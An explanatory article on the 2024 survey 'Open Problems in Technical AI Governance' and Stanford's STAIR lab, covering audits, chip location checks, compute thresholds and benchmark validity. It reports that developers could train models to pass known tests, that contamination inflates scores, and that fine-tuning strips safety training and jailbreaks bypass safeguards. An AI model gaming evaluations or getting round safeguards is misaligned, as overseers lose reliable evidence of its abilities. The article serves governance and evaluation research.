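# "Open Problems in Technical AI Governance": the 2024 survey and the part of the Stanford Trustworthy AI Research lab

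## What is technical AI governance, and how was the survey made?

Technical AI governance (TAIG) consists of the tests, security measures, hardware and studies that AI laws, standards and company policies depend on. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel and Bucknall, 2024) defines it as "technical analysis and tools for supporting the effective governance of AI". The survey came out as a preprint in July 2024 and in the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in April 2025. It contains 101 example research questions for technical researchers and funders who want to contribute to AI governance. Anka Reuel is a PhD student in computer science at Stanford University. Ben Bucknall did the work while at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute in Oxford.

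Reuel and Bucknall use "AI governance", which is broader than technical AI governance, to mean the processes and structures through which people make, carry out and enforce decisions about AI, including the norms and institutions that hold developers to account. One example is a law that requires a company to test its model for dangerous capabilities. The law has little effect without a test that reliably finds those capabilities, and such a test is technical AI governance.

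### The gap between policy and tools

*Position: Technical Research and Talent is Needed for Effective AI Governance* (Reuel, Soder and colleagues, 2024) was a forerunner of the survey and appeared about six weeks earlier. It compared the techniques that policy documents from the EU, the US and China relied on with the techniques that existed. Bucknall was one of its four authors. The EU document was the AI Act. The US documents were the non-binding Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights and President Biden's Executive Order 14110. The Chinese documents were the 2021 rules on recommendation algorithms and the 2022 rules on "deep synthesis", the official name for deepfakes and similar content. The paper left out China's later measures on generative AI for lack of space, although those bear most directly on chatbots.

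The mismatch is clearest for compute, meaning the chips and computing time a model uses. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once its training has taken more than 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic), and the provider must then notify the European Commission. But in mid-2024, as Reuel and colleagues point out, nobody had a method for verifying whether a company was training a large model at all, so the rule relied on providers to report honestly.

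The survey's other examples are similar. The AI Act requires providers of the riskiest general-purpose models to evaluate them with standardised, state-of-the-art protocols, but many kinds of risk had no evaluations at all, and researchers doubted whether some existing evaluations measured what they were meant to. The American Blueprint promises people "agency" over the use of their data, but developers often keep their training data secret, and an outsider with only black-box access (the ability to query a model, but not to see its weights and internals) has few ways to find out what data it was trained on.

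Some of the gaps that Reuel and colleagues list need more than new tools. The AI Act also requires developers to mitigate biases in their datasets, for example, but people disagree about what fairness is. Better software can measure fairness under a chosen definition, but people must still choose the definition. Reuel and colleagues acknowledge that such decisions are value-laden, and they present their research topics as examples rather than a ranking of the most urgent ones.

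The policies have changed since the paper appeared. President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 in January 2025, ending the reporting duties on which much of the American comparison rested. The EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and since August 2026 the Commission has had the power to fine providers who neglect them, so the European examples matter more now than they did in 2024.

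A good part of the position paper is about technical talent in government. According to figures from 2017, fewer than 1% of new AI PhDs in the US went into government, while more than 65% went into the private sector. The paper ends with two appeals to AI researchers, to work on the missing tools and to work more closely with policymakers. It also announces a research agenda for the tools, which the survey provides.

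In "Open Problems in Technical AI Governance", Reuel and Bucknall name three ways technical work can help governance, and the position paper has examples of each. One way is to identify where someone should intervene. For instance, researchers found that adversarial prompts could make language models reveal personal information, and in 2024 there was no robust safeguard against such leaks.

Technical AI governance can also inform a choice between policies. In a July 2024 talk with the same title as the survey, Bucknall (2024) explained that how well different options work may depend on technical details. Suppose a government wants the public to be able to recognise synthetic images. It can require companies that make image generators to watermark their output, or it can rely on software that detects synthetic images after the fact. By 2024, watermarking had advanced a good deal, but detecting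 unmarked content was still difficult in every medium. That is a reason to prefer watermarks, though they do not help identify images from a generator whose maker ignores the rule.

Finally, technical work can enhance policymakers' options by providing new ways to enforce rules, create incentives or support compliance. A chip that limits or reports how many computations it performs would let a regulator check whether a model meets the AI Act's computation threshold without relying on the provider's own report. Such a chip was a proposal in 2024. Bucknall added that technical AI governance is one of several components and serves social and political solutions.

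### Capacities and targets

The survey centers on a table with six rows and four columns. Each row is a capacity, something governance must be able to do, and each column is a target, a part of AI's production and use to which a capacity applies. Each cell gives one or two examples.

| Capacity | Data | Compute | Models and algorithms | Deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assessment | Finding problematic material in large datasets | Telling model training from other uses of chips | Reliable tests of a model's abilities | Measuring effects on society |
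| Access | Letting outsiders study datasets without breaching privacy | Narrowing inequalities in computing power | Opening models to auditors and researchers | Sharing records of real use |
| Verification | Checking a claim about training data | Checking where a chip is and what it runs | Checking claims about a model's properties | Watermarking outputs, detecting AI-generated content |
| Security | Preventing extraction of training data | Tamper-resistant hardware | Preventing theft of a model | Detecting attacks on a system in use |
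| Operationalization | Turning governance goals into concrete requirements | same | same | same |
| Ecosystem monitoring | Following how AI and its impacts develop | same | same | same |

The entries in the last two rows repeat because the work they describe is not divided by target. Operationalization means translating principles and laws into procedures and standards that engineers can follow. For example, whether a regulator should classify an AI system as high-risk may depend on the data behind it, the compute that went into it, the model's abilities and the setting in which people use it. A rule based on only one of these would misclassify some systems.

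Reuel and colleagues cite a warning from aviation. Engineers at the US Federal Aviation Administration did not fully understand the risks of flight-control software on the Boeing 737. The software was classified as low-risk, did not get closer scrutiny, and later contributed to the crashes that grounded the aircraft.

Ecosystem monitoring is general for a similar reason. Forecasting AI's environmental impact or mapping its supply chain requires tracking chips, models and finished products together.

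Assessment and verification are easy to confuse because both can concern the same fact about the same model. An assessor starts with an open question, such as what data the developer trained the model on. A verifier starts with a claim, such as that the developer trained the model on a particular dataset, and has to accept or reject it.

The second task is narrower, and the developer can help, for example by giving the verifier records of the training run to check. But the verifier must allow for the possibility that the developer is lying and chose the records to support the lie. The difficulty also depends on the claim. Showing that a model was trained only on a particular dataset is harder than showing that the dataset was part of the training, because it requires ruling out every other source.

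The AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. That summary is a claim, and a regulator who doubts it needs verification. Where no such duty exists, outsiders can rely only on assessment.

### How the authors built the list

Reuel and Bucknall describe their method in an appendix. They first searched the literature for the term "technical AI governance" and found nothing, although people were already working on the field's problems in 2024. They then widened the search to related work and used the results to draft a first version of the taxonomy.

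They then presented the draft to a focus group of five experts, and after that session they added the targets as a second dimension of the scheme. The lead authors had already used four similar headings in the position paper, which grouped its examples under data, compute, model and output, a division borrowed from earlier work by Bommasani and colleagues. The survey added the pairing of targets with capacities, so a reader can look up, for instance, what verification means for chips and what it means for datasets.

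Several rounds of work with more than 30 researchers and practitioners followed, in which the problems and questions took their final shape.

The survey collected expert judgement and was not a systematic review. This was perhaps the best method available for a field without a searchable literature. But a focus group of five people is small, and other specialists might well have produced a different list, with more questions in the areas they knew best. The authors call the catalog incomplete and admit that the taxonomy has limits.

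The journal version has 101 questions, but the Belfer Center's biography of Anka Reuel, from Reuel's time as a fellow there, gives the number as 89 "problem areas". The smaller number may come from an earlier version or be a count of something slightly different.

### The authors, and STAIR among them

The preprint had 31 authors and the journal version 33. Reuel and Bucknall contributed equally and randomized the order of their names. The others came from universities including Oxford, MIT and Montréal, policy institutes, non-profit groups, and companies such as Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for download. Lisa Soder, second author of the position paper, belongs to interface, a European technology policy think tank. The think tank's summary for a policy audience, also titled *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance*, describes the paper as the joint work of over 30 experts and points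 readers to an online repository of the questions.

According to a note on the first page, the paper covers so many topics that authorship does not entail endorsement of all of it, except for Reuel and Bucknall. The survey is therefore not proof that Yoshua Bengio, one of its authors and one of the best-known researchers in AI, holds a particular view about, say, chip security.

Stanford Trustworthy AI Research (STAIR) is the laboratory of Sanmi Koyejo, an assistant professor of computer science at Stanford. In *Sanmi Koyejo*, Koyejo describes its purpose as developing "measurement-theoretic foundations for trustworthy AI systems". That is, the lab treats tests of AI systems as measuring instruments and studies what their results mean. The lab's own description, *Group*, lists three themes: AI measurement science; trustworthy AI and society, which includes fairness and privacy; and applications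 in fields such as healthcare.

Koyejo, Reuel and Rylan Schaeffer, three of the survey's authors, belong to the lab. The evidence for their 2024 affiliations is stronger for some of them than for others.

Koyejo leads the lab. The survey lists a second affiliation for him, Virtue AI, a company he co-founded that provides AI safety and security products, according to his *Bio*.

Schaeffer was a PhD student at Stanford in September 2024, according to Imbue's podcast interview notes, *Rylan Schaeffer, Stanford* (2024). An undated STAIR member page describes Schaeffer as a student about to enter the third year. Schaeffer and Koyejo published a prize-winning paper on evaluation together in 2023, about whether the "emergent abilities" of language models are a mirage, according to Stanford University's *Research Topics*.

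Reuel may have joined Stanford Trustworthy AI Research (STAIR) only around the time of the survey. An older biography, Carnegie Council's *Anka Reuel*, mentions only the Stanford Intelligent Systems Laboratory and one adviser, its head, Mykel Kochenderfer. The Belfer Center biography, written after the survey appeared, lists Reuel at both that laboratory and STAIR, with Kochenderfer and Koyejo as joint advisers. By August 2026, STAIR's team list included Reuel and Schaeffer among its 16 PhD students.

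Mykel Kochenderfer, Gabriel Mukobi, Neel Guha and Alex Pentland also co-wrote the survey and had Stanford affiliations, but none of them appears on STAIR's team list, even among the alumni. Kochenderfer, the most prominent of the four, is an associate professor of aeronautics and astronautics who works on decision-making under uncertainty, with applications such as air traffic control, according to Schmidt Sciences' *Mykel Kochenderfer*.

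That leaves three STAIR members among the 33 authors. Under the paper's note on endorsement, Reuel is the only one of the three whose authorship implies endorsement of the whole text.

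## Which problems does the survey list in access, verification, security and putting rules into practice?

### Testing a model without receiving its weights

An outside auditor of a commercial model usually has only black-box access, as a customer does. If the model never explains how to make a weapon during the tests, the auditor cannot tell whether it is unable to or whether the prompts failed to elicit the answer. Reuel and Bucknall point out that such tests therefore give only a lower bound on the harm a model could do. The tests can also reveal a flaw without revealing its cause. An auditor with the weights could examine the model's internal workings, or retrain it slightly to uncover abilities that its refusals hide.

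Developers are reluctant to hand over a model's weights because anyone with a copy can run the model. One proposal is to run the tests in a trusted execution environment (TEE), a protected part of a chip that can run code privately and attest to what it ran. The developer loads the weights and the auditor loads the tests, both encrypted. The chip decrypts them internally, runs the tests and releases only the results that both sides agreed to share.

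Reuel and Bucknall want such a system to be easy for the developer to set up without weakening its cybersecurity. The system must also reveal nothing about the model to the auditor or about the tests to the developer, who could otherwise train the model to pass them. They found preliminary protocols for this but no established practice. Researchers also had little idea which audits need full access and which need only intermediate access, such as permission to fine-tune the model (train it further on new examples).

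In 2026, outside evaluators got deeper access by agreement with the developer, as in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. It could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR had the right to disclose whether its findings depended on redacted material. A TEE would not have solved this problem, because the evidence itself contained the secrets.

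More access of this kind may follow. Anthropic announced in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it plans to embed evaluators from several organisations and give them access comparable to that of its internal risk teams. De Boer reports in *California Just Passed Two Major AI Laws* that California has passed laws to certify independent AI auditors, but the state has until January 2029 to get the full registry running.

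### Locating a chip from signal delay

The US restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China, but Reuel and Bucknall describe the chips as easy to smuggle because nobody can tell where a chip is once it has left the country. GPS is a poor remedy because people can fake its signals. The survey's main suggestion is to estimate a chip's location from how long it takes to respond to trusted servers in known places.

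In a typical design, the server sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends it back, and the server checks the signature and the elapsed time. Because the number is random, nobody can prepare the reply in advance. No signal travels faster than light, so the distance *d* between server and chip has an upper limit:

*d* ≤ *ct*/2

Here *c* is the speed of light, about 300,000 km per second, and *t* is the time for the round trip. The 2 accounts for the signal travelling both ways. With a round trip of 10 milliseconds, light could cover 300,000 × 0.01 = 3,000 km, so the chip is at most 1,500 km from the server. If the server is in Singapore, the chip cannot be in mainland China, which is about 2,200 km away at its nearest point. Using several servers narrows the area further, since the chip has to be within range of all of them.

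The true distance is usually much shorter than the limit, because light in optical fibre travels at about two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum, cables take detours, and routers and the chip itself add delay. Each extra millisecond adds 150 km to the radius. At 20 milliseconds the radius from the Singapore server is 3,000 km, which is too large to rule out Shenzhen. A quick reply is still strong evidence that the chip is nearby, since a smuggler can delay a reply but cannot make it travel faster than light. A slow reply may only mean that the network is busy.

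The smuggler can still fake the chip's identity, however. The measurement locates whatever device holds the secret key, so anyone who copied the key could use the chip elsewhere while a small computer in Singapore answers in its place. The survey therefore also lists the problem of making chip IDs that are hard to fake. One candidate is a physical unclonable function, which uses tiny random manufacturing variations as a fingerprint. When the survey came out, it was still unclear how secure such IDs are and how much they would slow a chip down.

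By 2026 the debate had moved on to whether location checks are worth their cost. *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, favours a central system of timed signals, or "pings", with physical inspections to follow up leads. The report describes the cost as feasible but not trivial. It predicts that the system would produce leads and make smuggling more expensive, but warns of significant shortcomings that have had too little attention. It recommends letting companies try different methods before the government prescribes one.

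Congress has been considering a location requirement since May 2025, when lawmakers introduced the Chip Security Act. In November 2026 the act was one of three chip-security bills that might go into the Senate's annual defence bill, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, had called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the bill, said Nvidia representatives had told him privately, though never in writing, that the company could implement them.

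The bill might not lead to any pings, because the version that a House committee passed in March 2026 lets the Commerce Department choose among mechanisms that include periodic on-site audits, as Rehman (2026) notes in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*. Rehman, a blogger without legal training, objects that the text does not require the audits to be unannounced, so an owner could move smuggled chips before the inspectors arrive. The department would have up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement.

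### Proving that the audited model is the one in use

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, lets AI companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it, while government bodies get powers to check the companies' claims (GovAI, *Trust but Verify*, 2026). Even if a check were perfect, a company could show an auditor a cautious model and then serve its customers a different one.

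The survey proposes a two-stage audit that uses TEEs. In the first stage, the developer loads the whole system, including the model and any filters on its inputs and outputs, into a cluster of protected chips, and the auditor tests it there. The chips then issue a certificate that identifies exactly what they ran, and the certificate goes into a public registry. In the second stage, a customer who asks the system a question receives a new certificate with the answer, and the customer's software compares that certificate with the one in the registry. If the developer has changed anything, the two certificates do not match.

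The certificate only identifies a system, and the auditor judges whether it is safe. A harmless repair and the removal of a safety filter both break the match, so the certificate cannot be used to tell them apart. Systems are often updated faster than auditors can examine them, so developers would have to hold back improvements, pay for constant audits, or let customers get used to ignoring the warning. Reuel and Bucknall regard this as an open challenge. They also want the warning to be as easy to notice as a browser's alert about an insecure website.

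The other obstacle is that every test and every answer would have to run on protected chips. According to the survey, this would take so much extra computation that the method would probably suit only a few critical systems. When the journal version appeared in April 2025, Nvidia's H100 chip had a TEE, but most TEE designs did not protect work spread across several AI chips, which is how the largest models run. Outsiders had done little testing of TEEs on AI chips, and their tests of TEEs on ordinary processors had found many potential vulnerabilities. Zero-knowledge proofs are an alternative that can show mathematically that an answer came from particular weights without revealing the weights, but they were too slow for large models.

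### Sharing control of a model, and resisting harmful changes

Shared model governance means dividing control of a model so that nobody can run or train it without the others' consent. States that fund a joint AI project might want this, for example. The simplest method is to give each party a different part of the weights. But a party with a large part might be able to recreate the rest with much less training than a whole model needs. By 2018, researchers had begun to measure how much training this takes, but Reuel and Bucknall found little work on the method since then.

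Secure multi-party computation splits each weight into shares held by different parties. If a weight is 7, one party might receive 52 and the other −45, which add up to 7. If a computer picks the shares at random from a large enough range, neither share alone reveals anything about the weight. Each party can do additions on its own shares, but multiplications generally require the parties to exchange messages, and a large model performs billions of multiplications for each word it produces. Homomorphic encryption instead lets the computer work directly on encrypted weights, and reading the result requires every party's key.

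The survey reports that even the best encrypted methods made models run about 100 times slower, so an answer that normally takes 3 seconds would take 5 minutes. That might be tolerable for a rare and important decision, but hardly for a product with millions of users. TEEs should be faster because the chip works on unencrypted data inside its protected area and enforces the agreed rules, but all parties must then trust the chip. In 2025 the survey still called this use of TEEs hypothetical.

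Current oversight is far from shared control. Under Anthropic's plan, for example, embedded evaluators would verify safety practices, report incidents and monitor key figures, but they would not hold any key that the company needs to run its model.

Open-weight models raise the opposite problem, because anyone can download them and the developer gives up all control. Fine-tuning such a model on a small number of harmful examples is often enough to undo its safety training. The survey lists the problem of making models resist this while still allowing harmless fine-tuning, which is a main reason people want open weights. Some researchers try to make harmful fine-tuning so expensive that few people would attempt it, and others try to make the model unable to learn from harmful data.

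Attackers have the advantage because they can try one method after another on their own computers, and the developer cannot recall or repair the copies they hold. A defence that stops every known attack may fail against a new one. Reuel and Bucknall considered these defences too new for anyone to know how robust they were. Until someone establishes that, a developer who releases weights should expect some users to remove the safeguards.

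### Training compute as a legal trigger

A law on advanced AI has to define which models it covers. Training compute is a convenient criterion because a developer can estimate it before training begins, and a high threshold exempts small companies. The EU AI Act uses a threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> operations, while President Biden's Executive Order 14110 set one of 10<sup>26</sup> for its reporting duty. The journal version of the survey, which appeared three months after the order was revoked, still describes that duty as current.

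The American threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations remains in state law, in California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027. Illinois also has a frontier-AI law, and AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* compares the three states' rules on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

Reuel and Bucknall doubt that compute is a good measure of risk, because a small model with targeted training can outperform a larger one. It is also unclear which computations count, since developers may use other models to prepare the training data, and users can add abilities after training. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies* similarly argues that distillation (training one model on another's output) and synthetic data can take a lot of computation that the rules often leave out. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) had already warned that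 better algorithms would let developers reach the same abilities with less compute.

This has now happened. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took under 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train, according to Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). The figure includes the later stages of training, according to backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*. A model that took 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations would be above the European threshold and below the Californian one. California's law still covers Anthropic if it has trained even one model above the Californian threshold, because the law's general duties apply to the developer. But a company that kept every model just under 10<sup>26</sup> operations could build very capable systems that the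 law doesn't cover.

One possible response is to combine a lower threshold with a test of the company's size. In its *Advanced AI Framework* of June 2026, Anthropic (2026) proposed covering developers whose models take more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations if they also earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. It added that a threshold based on capabilities may make sense later. Such a threshold would be closer to what lawmakers care about, but it depends on reliable tests of capabilities.

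Another candidate is pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. In November 2026, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that companies agree on limits based partly on loss, and pass each limit only once they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Loss reflects better algorithms as well as more compute. But it doesn't capture the effects of reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems, so two models with the same loss may differ greatly in ability. Kaplan thinks loss is an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks in using it as a limit. For now, compute is best used to decide which developers to examine more closely.

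### Monitoring, and a conflict between access and security

Thresholds and audits depend on knowing what developers do with their data and chips. For data, the survey lists the problems of finding illegal or harmful items among trillions of samples and removing them without showing others where to find them. For compute, it includes the question of whether a cloud company can recognise a large training run without spying on customers, some of whom may split the work across several accounts. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that AI companies log all their computing by purpose and publish the totals. They concede that the basic version could not verify a slowdown in AI development, but argue that stronger auditing could keep the error to about 6% even if companies tried to cheat. For ecosystem monitoring, Anthropic has begun to publish figures on how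 much of its AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee its AI agents, and how it divides its compute.

Reuel and Bucknall acknowledge that progress on one capacity can set back another. An auditor may want to see a model's logits, the scores it gives to each possible next word, because they show more than the final answer. But researchers have used logits to work out confidential details of a model's design. Ordinary answers can be enough to train an imitation of the model, which attackers can then use to find prompts that also break the original. In an essay on AI leadership, Anthropic accuses Chinese labs of copying American models through large-scale distillation.

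A developer who wants to prevent such copying has good reason to hide the logits and limit queries, but this would also hamper honest auditors. Giving deeper access only to certified auditors would ease the conflict. However, it would give whoever certifies them considerable power over who may examine a model, and academics without a certificate might have less access than they do now.

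## Where do STAIR's interests in evaluation appear?

An auditor with full access to a model still needs tests that give meaningful results. Reuel and Bucknall discuss such tests mainly under assessment and return to them under access, where the problem is keeping test questions out of training data. In these passages they cite five works by STAIR researchers.

### What a clean test result leaves open

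As with black-box audits, a test that finds no harmful behaviour gives only a lower bound on what a model can do. Small changes in a prompt's wording can change the model's answer, so the testers may have used the wrong prompts.

Statistics helps only partly. Suppose testers draw 1,000 prompts at random from ordinary use and the model answers all of them safely. If it failed on 0.3% of such prompts, the chance of 1,000 safe answers would be 0.997<sup>1000</sup>, or about 5%, so the testers can be fairly confident that the true rate is lower. But at a rate just under 0.3%, a model that answers a million prompts a day would still fail almost 3,000 times daily. The estimate also doesn't cover attackers, because they don't choose prompts at random.

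Nobody can try every prompt, either. Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. GPT-2, an older model, had a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, which allows roughly 50,000<sup>20</sup>, or 10<sup>94</sup>, different strings of 20 tokens. Reuel and Bucknall put the number of particles in the observable universe at about 10<sup>80</sup>. Red-teamers, who deliberately try to make a system misbehave, therefore search where they expect problems. By 2024 they could use language models to write attacks and grade the replies, but this took a lot of computing and human guidance, and they still missed many failures.

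*DecodingTrust* (2023), a STAIR-linked work by Wang, Chen and colleagues, including Schaeffer and Koyejo, shows how much the choice of prompts matters. It tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from eight perspectives, including toxicity, stereotypes, privacy and fairness. GPT-4 was usually more trustworthy on standard benchmarks (shared sets of test tasks with a scoring rule). But it was more vulnerable to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards, possibly because it followed misleading instructions more precisely. Someone who ran only the standard benchmarks would have missed this. *From Interpretability to Control* (2026), which looks back on six years of a workshop on trustworthy language technology, places *DecodingTrust* among the first broad evaluations of proprietary models, but describes benchmarks of this kind as snapshots of a single moment.

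Reuel and Bucknall hoped that studying a model's internal mechanisms would help where tests of behaviour fall short, but at the time researchers had hardly tried this in practice. They also noted that interpreting these mechanisms requires simplifying them, so an account of a model's internals could leave out what an evaluator is looking for.

Another suggestion is to test the evaluations themselves. Researchers can build a small model with a known flaw, called a "model organism", and check whether an evaluation detects the flaw. This works less well for abilities that appear only in the most capable models, and these abilities are often the ones regulators worry about.

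Agents, which use tools and carry out tasks over many steps, make all of this harder. Users can give an agent new instructions and tools, so a developer can hardly foresee everything people will do with it. Reuel and Bucknall also report that many agent benchmarks had too few held-back tasks, so developers could tune their agents to the published ones and get scores that were poor evidence of how the agents would do on other work. When several agents interact, the group may do things that none of its members would do alone. If one agent misreads a price and another places an order based on it, someone has to work out which of them caused the loss. The survey lists tracing such chains of events as an open problem. The problem has since become more pressing, because by 2026 models did much of their work as agents, sometimes in large teams.

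### Whether a test measures the right thing

Construct validity means that a test measures the concept it claims to measure. The survey's example is MMLU, a widely used benchmark of multiple-choice questions from many academic subjects. Its name stands for "Massive Multitask Language Understanding", but Reuel and Bucknall consider it unclear how far answering such questions correctly indicates understanding. A model might answer correctly by recalling a fact or picking up on a clue in the answer options. They suggest borrowing methods from psychology, where researchers have long had to measure things they cannot observe directly, such as intelligence.

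An evaluation has ecological validity if its results carry over to real use. A model might do well on a medical exam, where each question contains all the relevant facts, and do badly with a patient who forgets to mention a symptom. Most benchmarks in 2024 tested the model by itself and tended to measure what was easy to count. Reuel and Bucknall wanted researchers to check how closely benchmark scores track performance in use, build simulated environments, and run more studies with human participants. Such studies are expensive, which is one reason they were rare.

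In the passage on keeping test data clean, the survey cites a study on benchmarks as "Reuel et al., forthcoming" but doesn't list it in the references. The study is probably *BetterBench*, by Reuel, Hardy and colleagues (2024), since the subject, date and first author all fit. They reviewed the literature, interviewed more than 20 policymakers, developers, users and researchers, and drew up 46 criteria for a good benchmark. They then scored 24 benchmarks on each criterion, giving 0, 5, 10 or 15 points. At least two authors reviewed each benchmark and had to agree on the score.

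An average score of 10 counted as reasonably good. MMLU scored lowest, at 5.5. GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, scored 11.0. Developers reported results on both without mentioning the difference in quality, and the UK AI Safety Institute included both in its testing software. Seventeen of the 24 benchmarks had no easy-to-run script for reproducing the original results.

The most serious finding may be that 14 of the 24 benchmarks came without repeated runs or any measure of statistical uncertainty. Suppose model A scores 72% and model B scores 70%. If A's score varies between 68% and 76% from run to run, its two-point lead may be luck, and a reader who sees only one score per model can't tell.

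Most of BetterBench's criteria concern whether a benchmark is well documented, usable and maintained, and all the criteria carry equal weight. Reuel and colleagues left out whether a benchmark captures the concept it is meant to measure, because judging that would take experts in each field. A high score therefore means that the benchmark's makers worked carefully, but the benchmark could still lack construct validity.

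### When the answers are in the training data

Developers train models on text from across the web, where researchers publish many of their test questions. A model that has seen a question with its answer may get it right from memory. This is called contamination, and it can happen by accident or because someone wants a better score.

*Pretraining on the Test Set Is All You Need* (Schaeffer, 2023) makes the point through parody. It announces phi-CTNL (pronounced "fictional"), a model with only a million parameters that scores 100% on MMLU and several other well-known benchmarks. Its "high quality" training data consists of the benchmarks themselves. Reuel and Bucknall cite the parody alongside conventional studies of the problem.

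They describe several remedies, each with a weakness. OpenAI and Meta compared their models' scores on questions that might have been in the training data with their scores on the rest. Other researchers wrote a new, equally difficult version of GSM8k, a set of grade-school maths problems, and some models did much worse on it, but repeatedly writing new questions is expensive. A benchmark's makers can also add a canary string, a unique code that lets developers find the test and filter it out, but this fails if someone copies the questions without the code.

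A test set avoids the problem as long as it stays private, but outsiders then have to trust whoever runs the test. One proposal, called hashmarks, is to publish the questions along with a cryptographic fingerprint of each answer. The fingerprint lets anyone check a proposed answer without revealing the correct one. This works better for questions with many possible answers than for multiple choice, where a cheat could try every option.

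Work on contamination continued in 2026, at STAIR and elsewhere. Most earlier studies had dealt with multiple-choice tests, so Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), with Koyejo as the last author, examined tests in which a model has to write out a solution. In *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations*, they trained models of different sizes on web text mixed with varying numbers of copies of MATH, a benchmark of mathematics problems. Controlling the number of copies let them measure the effect of contamination directly, which is impossible with a commercial model whose training data is secret.

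Johnny Tian-Zheng Wei (2026) proposed correcting inflated scores as well as detecting them. Before training, the developer adds some test questions to the training data at known rates. The gain on those questions then gives an estimate of how much contamination has raised the rest of the score. The method needs the developer's cooperation.

### The "mirage" argument about emergent abilities

Forecasts of what the next generation of models can do depend on whether abilities grow gradually. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. If dangerous abilities emerge this way, a regulator may get no warning.

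*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) instead attributes many of the sudden jumps to the way researchers score the answers. According to Quanta Magazine, Koyejo credits the idea to Schaeffer, who noticed that a model's performance seemed to change with the measure used.

Suppose the right answer to a question is five tokens long and the model gets each token right with probability *p*, independently of the others. If the scoring rule accepts only a completely correct answer, the chance of success is *p*<sup>5</sup>. Now let *p* rise in equal steps from one model to the next:

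| Chance of getting each token right | Chance of getting all five right | Average number of tokens right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.0003 | 1.00 |
| 0.35 | 0.005 | 1.75 |
| 0.50 | 0.03 | 2.50 |
| 0.65 | 0.12 | 3.25 |
| 0.80 | 0.33 | 4.00 |
| 0.95 | 0.77 | 4.75 |

On a test of 100 questions, the two weakest models would probably score zero and seem to lack the ability. Between *p* = 0.5 and *p* = 0.8, the score jumps from 0.03 to 0.33. In the last column, the same answers from the same models get credit for each correct token, and the score rises in a straight line.

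Schaeffer and colleagues found this pattern in real models. When they scored addition problems with measures that give partial credit, larger models got steadily more of the digits right, and the sudden jump disappeared. This is encouraging for governance, because someone who measures *p* in today's models and sees it rising steadily could predict the jump in the middle column before anyone builds a model that shows it.

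Quanta Magazine reported that other scientists said the paper does not fully dispel the idea of emergence. The main difficulty is that all-or-nothing scoring is often the right choice. Someone who needs a sum can't use an answer with only four of its five digits correct, and a dangerous five-step procedure may be harmless until a model gets every step right. On such tasks, a jump in the score reflects a real change in what people can do with the model, even if the underlying ability grew smoothly.

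The prediction also turned out to be harder than the simple case suggests. A year later, in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024), Schaeffer, Koyejo and others examined why specific abilities are hard to forecast when pretraining loss follows a regular curve. Part of their answer is that scores on multiple-choice tests depend on the probabilities a model gives to the wrong options as well as the right one, so a forecaster would have to predict how both change. For example, a larger model may give the correct option a probability of 0.4, up from 0.3 in a smaller model, and still get the question wrong because its probability for one wrong option has risen to 0.5.

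*Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* examines the practice of training models on material that resembles a test but doesn't contain its questions. This is legitimate, but it can make one family of models look better than another merely because the first had more of this training. It also distorts claims about emergence, and the apparent jumps in ability fade as models train on the kind of task in the test.

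The survey does not cover this debate. Reuel and Bucknall cite the 2023 paper as one of three references for the claim that testing can give an incomplete picture of a model's abilities. They cite the 2024 paper for the claim that models can have unpredicted abilities that evaluations miss. In their section on forecasting, they ask how to extrapolate from current systems to future ones, the question both papers address, but they cite neither paper there.

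### Who contributed the evaluation problems?

The survey has no statement of who wrote which part, not even in the acknowledgements or the appendix on method. The only evidence is the overlap in subject and the citations.

The survey covers reliable tests, validity and contamination, which are central interests of the lab. The citations would fit well with Schaeffer or Koyejo having suggested references or commented on drafts. But the mirage paper and DecodingTrust had both won prizes at a leading conference, so Reuel and Bucknall may well have cited them without prompting.

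The survey's interest in evaluation could equally have come from its other contributors. The passages on evaluation cite well over a hundred works. Much of the material on the limits of black-box tests rests on Stephen Casper's research, and the call for tests in realistic settings rests on Lujain Ibrahim's. Irene Solaiman had written on measuring social impact, and Lewis Hammond on groups of agents. The discussion of construct validity, the topic closest to STAIR's later work, rests on papers by Deborah Raji and other researchers outside the lab.

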